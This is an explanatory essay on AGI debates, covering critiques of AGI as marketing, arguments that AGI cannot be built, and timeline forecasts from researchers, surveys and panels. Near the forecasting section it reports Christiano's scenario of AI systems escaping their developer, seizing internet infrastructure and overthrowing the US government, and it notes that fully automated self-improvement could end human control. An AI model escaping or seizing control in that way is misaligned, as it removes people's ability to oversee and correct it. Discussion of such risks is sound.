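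Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for medicine, and weaker for businesses that exist mostly on computers. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting the scan reader to the hospital's records, training the staff and drafting the application to the regulator. But some delays don't depend on intelligence. If doctors want to know whether a cancer drug helps patients survive for five years, they have to wait five years, unless they accept some earlier sign that it works. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay on milestones also leaves out military uses, where governments might accept risks that a hospital would not.

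### What Narayanan and Kapoor now accept about self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI could automate AI research and so build better versions of itself. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that this could speed up progress without limit, because researchers would still need real-world data, computing power and original ideas. They added, "We could be wrong about this," and called for early warning systems.

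By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that recursive self-improvement "is achievable in the lab", but he said the phrase could mean anything from the decades-old practice of automatically searching for better settings to replacing the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI. He also argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate achievements, none of which implies another.

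He told the conference, "We're not AI skeptics," and he agrees that AGI is already here if it means AI that can transform the economy. He thinks today's models could do that over a couple of decades even if they never improved. But he thinks humanlike AI is still a very long way off, mainly because machines lack human creativity, though he describes his explanations for this as hypotheses.

In September, commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much work its staff hand over to AI, Narayanan wrote that agents' current weaknesses in creativity and judgement might soon disappear, so he would not base his argument on them. He argued that people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and that this would keep them in control. Full self-improvement, with no people in the process, could end that control. He thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

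In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones such as research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found a similar weakness. When they asked agents to match a new training technique that people had invented, the best attempts achieved only 15% of its gains.

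Kapoor and colleagues complain that both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics assume superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle, while other people use those obstacles as a reason to keep things as they are. Kapoor's group thinks work should begin with the obstacles. If clinical trials are slow, for instance, someone should find out whether simulations could replace part of them.

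Narayanan and Kapoor still deny that AGI is a milestone, but they now treat full self-improvement as close to one. Narayanan said in Seoul that the "normal technology" framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as his example.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, thinks that date is close. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks one year would then bring so much progress that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

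Patel predicts what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly predict what it will change. If AI matched every expert in 2030 and hospitals took another 20 years to reorganise around it, all three would have been largely right. They would still disagree about creativity, because Patel's forecast contradicts Narayanan's view that AI has a "very long way to go" there. Cotra and Narayanan also discuss a limit on invention itself in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers of a travel-booking agent have to let it make real mistakes before it can learn from them, and customers may not want it to make those mistakes on their bookings.

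### AGI as ideology and marketing

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They say the term also helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money. They think definitions of AGI tend to suit whoever offers them. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a superhuman system would not count as AGI if its makers gave it away free.

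Hanna and Bender argue that taking AGI seriously encourages people to believe that a program that is good at one thing, predicting words, can do science or repair public services. California's governor, for example, has suggested using AI to solve homelessness. They say it also gives people an excuse to abandon the social contract, because anyone who expects AGI to create limitless wealth can treat today's problems as temporary. They add that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives had passed. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society.

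Bender applies much of this to AI as a whole. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth and argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna is director of research, and the philosopher Émile Torres connect the goal of building AGI to seven overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that developers use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to escape responsibility for harming marginalised people. They also argue that engineers can't properly test an undefined system for safety, and should build systems for specific tasks instead.

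The history may explain why some people want AGI, but it can't show whether or when anyone will build it. Chemistry owes a good deal to alchemists. (*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".) The point about testing is stronger and doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test brakes by braking, but nobody can list everything a general system might do. Developers can test it for particular dangerous abilities, but a good result covers only the abilities they tested.

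The main reply to Hanna and Bender is that a vague word can still refer to things people can measure. Nobody knows exactly how much money makes a person rich, but it's easy to count millionaires. Similarly, forecasters can drop the term AGI and ask when a single system will complete nine out of ten week-long office projects to the client's satisfaction. The answer would matter to office workers even if companies talked about AGI only to raise money.

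Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as good at one thing is also misleading. Predicting words is how a chatbot produces many kinds of writing, much as a person can type a contract, a proof or a love letter by pressing keys. Hanna and Bender's point about homelessness is stronger, because producing text doesn't build houses. It is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about obstacles outside the laboratory.

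Critics who dismiss AGI as hype also take a political risk. *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, argues that the left has mostly refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. A trade union that assumed talk of AGI was only marketing would have no plan if its members' jobs began to disappear. This argument is unlikely to persuade Bender. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) rejects even a middle position that acknowledges the harms of these systems but allows for responsible use. Bender and Muldowney object to the systems, the companies behind them and those companies' influence on governments, so better models would not answer their criticism.

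Some executives who sell AI have tired of the term AGI. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About ‘AGI’?* reports that Altman called it "not a super useful term", while Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, described it as marketing "hypnosis". Gizmodo attributes this change to the inability of LLMs to deliver AGI. That explanation looks weaker since September 2026, when Brockman and Huang said that AGI had arrived, though their announcements also show that some executives still find the term useful.

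OpenAI had meanwhile begun to talk about AI that can do research by itself, and critics have since turned to that idea. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as another speculative idea that supports the AI boom. He discusses a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress in that year without the help.

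Patel cites the same report as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to want to see the redacted evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

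## Arguments that AGI cannot be built

A minority of sceptics think that no computer will ever match human intelligence, or that finding the right program would take more effort than is feasible. LeCun, by contrast, has no doubt that machines will equal people. The minority need stronger arguments than he does, because they have to rule out methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Dreyfus on skill

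Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and expanded his criticism into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at the time wrote down facts and rules for a program to apply. Dreyfus thought this could never produce human intelligence, because skilled people don't work from rules.

He and his brother Stuart later used driving as an example. A beginner follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by feel, allowing for the hill and the load, and often can't state a rule that would give the same result. The brothers concluded that a program made of rules would never become an expert.

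Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a robot waiter has a rule to clear a plate when the customer has finished. It needs another rule to recognise when someone has finished, such as checking whether the knife and fork are lying together. It then needs an exception for a customer who has put them down to tell a story, and a way to recognise storytelling. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in the situation, so a hungry person, for example, doesn't have to work out that food matters.

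Much of this argument does not apply to systems that learn. An LLM learns from examples when a reply sounds rude, without being given a list of rules. The computer does follow exact rules when it multiplies and adds the model's parameters, but Dreyfus's claim was about rules for the skill itself. A driver's brain cells also obey exact physical laws while the driver changes gear by feel.

By the late 1980s the Dreyfus brothers accepted that neural networks could do without such rules, but questioned whether the networks could generalise as people do. A network trained only on pictures of cows in fields might treat the grass as part of what makes something a cow. It would need to judge similarity as people do, and the brothers thought this might require human needs and emotions and a humanlike body.

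Researchers can test how far intelligence depends on having a body. LLMs often generalise much as people do, although they have no bodily needs such as hunger, perhaps because they learn from text that people with bodies wrote. Robots are further behind. Even if intelligence needs a body, engineers can build one, so this version of the argument doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

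In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system can't prove. A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

Gödel did this by constructing a formula, G, that amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in this system." If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So if the system is consistent, G can't be proved in it, which means G is true.

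Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the statements it can establish are those that some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a formula G that it can't establish.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

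An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the new system would have an unprovable formula of its own. A machine that kept adding such formulas automatically would still be following a fixed rule, so Gödel's method would apply to it too. The computing pioneer Alan Turing had already objected that beating one machine is only a "petty triumph", since another machine could answer the question. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior.

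The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Careful inspection may not be enough to establish that. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

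The difficulty is worse if the machine is supposed to model the person's own mind. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, so it would have no unprovable G.

Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argued that people withdraw one of the two statements when they notice the conflict, whereas a truly inconsistent system would assert anything. He accepted that people can't prove their consistency formally, but thought they could argue for it informally and had to assume it in order to think at all.

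These are good reasons to believe that people usually reason well. But a machine could also believe on informal grounds that it was consistent, even though, like Lucas, it couldn't prove its own consistency.

*Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, says his argument looks rather like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". A well-known example in the debate is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true if he is consistent. Anyone else, including a computer, can say that it is true, but this does not make the computer cleverer than Lucas.

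Turing had also pointed out that the argument from Gödel applies only to machines that make no mistakes. "But this is not a requirement for intelligence," he wrote. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* quotes this remark and objects that machines that sometimes make random errors have the same limits. That is true, but people make mistakes too, so a machine could match them without being able to settle every question.

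Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians can't be discovering truths only by an algorithm that they know to be sound, meaning that it never gives a false result. If they were, they could see that the algorithm's Gödel formula G is true, although the algorithm can't establish it.

Mathematicians might still be using an algorithm that they don't know or that is slightly unsound. This seems quite possible, since nobody knows what algorithm, if any, the brain uses. Penrose thought it implausible and concluded that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate, perhaps quantum effects in tiny structures inside its cells. Most neuroscientists doubt this. If he were right, engineers might still be able to build a device that used the same physics, though it wouldn't be a computer in the usual sense.

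Lucas's conclusion is also less of an obstacle to AGI than it sounds. He accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects". Most people have never heard of Gödel's theorem, so a machine could match the median person without overcoming the limit it sets. The AI systems that helped to prove famous theorems in 2026 did so despite being subject to that limit.

Lucas allowed that people might build a mind out of "very, very complicated systems of, say, valves and relays". If such a system became unpredictable even in principle and could answer Gödel's question, he would say that it was no longer a machine. His argument may therefore not rule out building AGI.

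### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made a different argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They are materialists, so they don't claim that minds have a non-physical part. They argue that computers can run only algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can adequately model a complex system. Because human intelligence comes from such a system, they conclude that no computer will ever reproduce it. They defend the book against its critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

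A complex system, as they use the term, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, develops new ways of behaving and reacts differently in different contexts. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex in this sense, because its parts follow fixed rules and an engineer can calculate what it will do.

Such systems are also non-ergodic, which means that following one case for a long time may not give the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so nearly everyone loses money over time. If each player starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has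 about 50 cents.

Statistical theory guarantees that a trained model will do well on new cases, but only if they come from the same distribution as its training examples, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this guarantee never applies to human life, because it keeps producing situations outside any distribution a model could have learned from.

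But a model can do well without a guarantee, as people often do in a new job. The gamble is also easy to model even though it is non-ergodic, since anyone can calculate both averages on paper. Landgrebe and Smith say the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must explain why nobody can model those systems.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that AGI must do what a brain does but need not do it in the same way. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which is producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which is following the same procedure. A pocket calculator simulates a pupil's long multiplication without emulating it. The book assumes that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system", but Rapaport says that many, if not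 most, AI researchers are not trying to do that.

He also thinks the book's standard of precision is too high. For example, it requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, although human drivers aren't. A better test would be whether the cars have fewer serious accidents. The book's argument also covers only "known" types of mathematical model, not types that nobody has invented yet.

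Landgrebe and Smith wrote in an earlier paper, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), that machines can emulate a mind only partially, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. The comparison helps their critics, because a partial forecast can be very useful. A forecaster also has to predict what one particular atmosphere will do, while an AI doctor only has to give good advice, not predict what any particular human doctor would say.

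Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2026 paper that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs that behaviour. This shows that brains depend on their parts, but a different design might not need the same ones, just as an electric car doesn't need the fuel pump that a petrol car does.

Other critics rely on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is unproven, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles. They accept that the brain's behaviour might be computable with that knowledge, so their claim that AGI will never be built depends on limits to what people can find out. But building an intelligent system may not require such knowledge,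 since brains evolved without anyone measuring their particles, and developers train LLMs without first writing down equations for their abilities.

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that training can make up for this lack of knowledge. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. But the proof doesn't show that training will find the right network, and it assumes that the function stays the same. Both points are correct, but they don't show that training will fail, so only experiments can settle whether it will.

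Landgrebe and Smith expect experiments to support their argument. They cite a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved in a popular programming test. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and evidence that some models had memorised answers. But some of the flawed problems rejected correct programs, which made the model look worse than it was. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible, but predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests that use material absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, from a month before their paper, make that prediction look doubtful.

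They also argue, much as Dreyfus did, that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and that no relevant training data could ever exist. But a camera can record a movement that nobody can describe. Robot video, for example, helped V-JEPA 2 learn to guide simple grasps. The video was relevant data, even though simple grasps are a long way from a carpenter's skill.

### Van Rooij and colleagues on learning from people

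van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a human-level program could exist in principle. They argue that nobody can find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect data. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that don't exist yet, and has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

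Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is the program's response to a situation s, B_s is the set of responses people might give, and B is the set of all possible responses. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the situation's description gets longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of the description's length, n. If people might give 10 out of 1,000 possible responses, a random guess would be right 1% of the time, and a program that was right 1.1% of the time might be good enough. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

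Their proof compares it with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve many problems that most experts believe have no fast solution.

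Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best program did clearly better than chance, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that puzzle is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is too.

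They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" and say that people who find one very human-like haven't tested it critically enough.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks they have proved something else. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the source of the data changes partway through the argument. At first the samples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a fast program can sample, and Ingenia's method has to work on every such source.

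Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. The proof's conditions can also be met by a source that produces its labels with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so that it is extremely hard to recover. Nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such a source. A method could learn what people do and still fail on the scrambled data.

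Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out things computers can already do. If the pairs were photographs and labels from ImageNet, a well-known image collection, the proof would imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues say the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's, because they gave Ingenia perfect data. But they also required a method that works on every data source, which could make Ingenia's task much harder than the real one.

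To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, even for a method that suits it as well as convolutional networks suit images. It would not be enough to find a part of human behaviour that nobody could learn, such as the messages people write in a code with a secret key. Another person couldn't predict those messages without the key either, so a machine could fail at this and still be as capable as a human.

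The proof covers only sources that a fast program can sample, and van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that it still allows sources that look nothing like human behaviour. His objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that machines can't learn human behaviour, not that he has proved they can.

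In the workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that intractability arguments rely on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven assumption that, roughly, some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. He observes that physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. However, evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so this is a better reply to broad claims of intractability than to van Rooij's theorem.

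Whether a machine has reached AGI also depends on which tasks it will face. Suppose a system scores 99% on nine tasks and 0% on a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its average is 89.1%, but if only the tenth comes up, its average is zero. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves more generally that a system's lowest average over all possible mixtures of tasks is its score on its worst task. A person would also fail a test that allowed every mixture, so both sides have to say which tasks they mean.

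### Searle's Chinese Room

People often take the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, as a reason to think AGI is impossible. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols and passes back the ones the book prescribes, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese, so a computer doesn't understand anything just because it runs the right program.

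Many critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person, who is only one part of it, doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and do all the work mentally, and would still not understand Chinese.

Whichever side is right, the argument sets no limit on what machines can do, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are excellent. People who passed in legal questions would get sound legal advice.

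The term "strong AI" causes some of the confusion. Searle used it for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in *Integral Biomathics*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* uses it for the view that people could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. Searle argues against the first claim. A machine that understood nothing could still do most cognitive tasks as well as the median person, which would make it AGI by Google DeepMind's definition.

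## When safety researchers, surveyed experts and the public expect AGI

In November 2026 six forecasters who worry about advanced AI predicted that machines able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In spring 2026 the median expert on a large forecasting panel had expected AGI around 2050. LeCun's ten-year estimate from Davos, which runs to January 2036, is later than the six forecasters' prediction but earlier than the panel's.

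The two groups were also predicting different things. The forecasters estimated when AI could do one kind of job at a few companies, while the panel estimated when it would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every kind of desk job, at a reasonable price.

### The AI Futures Project

The forecasters' group, the AI Futures Project, became known through its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario described how AI might take over its own development during 2027 and become superhuman. Many people took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

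The most likely year in a forecast can be earlier than the median. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's first author, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave at least a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2050.

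Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later until about the end of 2025 and have moved earlier since. While the team was writing the scenario, his median forecast for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a more modest milestone, the "automated coder", was late 2029. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

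AI was also progressing more slowly than the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. They raised the figure to roughly 75% in July. By then Kokotajlo had brought his forecast for the automated coder forward to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

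In November, all six forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development a lot. By this they meant, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The six also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. That would be AGI by Google DeepMind's definition, but a superhuman AI researcher might not be, since it could be much worse at law or medicine.

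The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at twice its old speed, and that without AI it would have reached only 1.2 times the old speed. This implies that AI multiplied the speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. But METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a total speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If the total were 1.3 times and AI again accounted for 80% of the increase, the multiplier would be only about 1.2.

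Lifland and colleagues estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways. They extended the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, and got July or September 2027. Anthropic's record of how far it had automated its research tasks pointed to late 2027, and self-reports of how much AI speeds up people's work pointed to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in which AI had a 1.7-fold effect by November 2026.

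The dates are close together, but several of the methods depend on figures from inside one company. If those figures are too high, the dates will all be too early. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic, and could not reach strong conclusions about why their earlier model was wrong.

### Other safety researchers and the heads of Google DeepMind

Other people who worry about AI took METR's report seriously but did not all accept 2027 as the date. In his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their own work was going.

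Ajeya Cotra, known for her detailed AI forecasts, called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes her view that "naively" the report points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. She used "naively" to warn against reading the report too simply.

Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave the most alarming date. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he described AI systems escaping from their developer, taking over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrowing the US government. He thought this might plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, and stressed that timelines are highly uncertain. Someone could make this claim while thinking that such a takeover will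 probably come much later, or never.

Hinton and Bengio had shortened their estimates in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Hinton told the New York Times that May that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. He now predicted 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "without much confidence". Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that researchers who had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, himself included, now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Although Hinton and LeCun are famous for disagreeing about AI, the middle of Hinton's range is around the end of 2035, almost exactly when LeCun's ten years end.

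Some safety researchers have given much later dates. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, suggested in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AGI was about eighty years away, and noted that this was considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate. He wanted work on safety to begin anyway. His estimate points to around 2099, probably later than LeCun had in mind when he said "decades" in 2017. Russell made this estimate before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what he expects now.

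In the Forethought essay, written in 2026, Ord gives a median of 2038 for "transformative AI", which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He is 80% confident that it will take between 3 and 100 years, which means arriving between 2029 and about 2126. His median is later than LeCun's estimate from Davos, though transformative AI is also a higher bar than human-level AI. Ord still wants governments to prepare for an early arrival, because he thinks there is about a one in five chance of it happening within five years.

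The heads of Google DeepMind expect AGI sooner than Ord does. In October 2026, Hassabis forecast it in two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. He had shortened his forecast from "five to 10 years" within nine months. His co-founder Shane Legg wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AGI around 2028, and in 2023 he told Patel that he still gave it a 50% chance by then.

### Surveys of AI researchers

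Surveys of AI researchers have usually produced later dates than these. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the first, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median answer was a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. In the previous survey, only a year earlier, the median date for a 50% chance was 2060.

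*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their median answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the median for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, though the two questions are nearly the same. If machines could do all of a dentist's tasks better and more cheaply, from drilling teeth to calming nervous patients, a clinic could hand over the whole job. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents either imagined people keeping certain jobs anyway, such as the priesthood, or did not think carefully.

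The researchers were inconsistent about their own job too. They gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do it by 2033, and 10% by 2043. But they gave a 25% chance that a machine able to do every task would exist by the early 2030s, and such a machine could also do an AI researcher's tasks. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two versions of the question and estimates that the median expert sees a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A journalist could therefore accurately report that AI researchers expect this in 2047, that they expect it in 2116, or that they think it unlikely before 2048.

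*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, a more representative sample would give even later dates. But the respondents have expected nearer events later than they happened, which suggests their dates should be moved earlier. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

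The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. In its 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents considered this unlikely or very unlikely. So in early 2025, most of these respondents shared LeCun's doubt about scaling. The result doesn't show when they expected AGI, and "current approaches" is vague, since respondents may or may not have included AI agents, or training by reward on problems that a computer can check.

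### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey the institute ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

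The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The headline year of 2050 is earlier than the panel's overall median, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who gives that an 80% chance, and expects it by 2050 half of the time if it does happen, is giving AGI a 40% chance by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional one has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. (The calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

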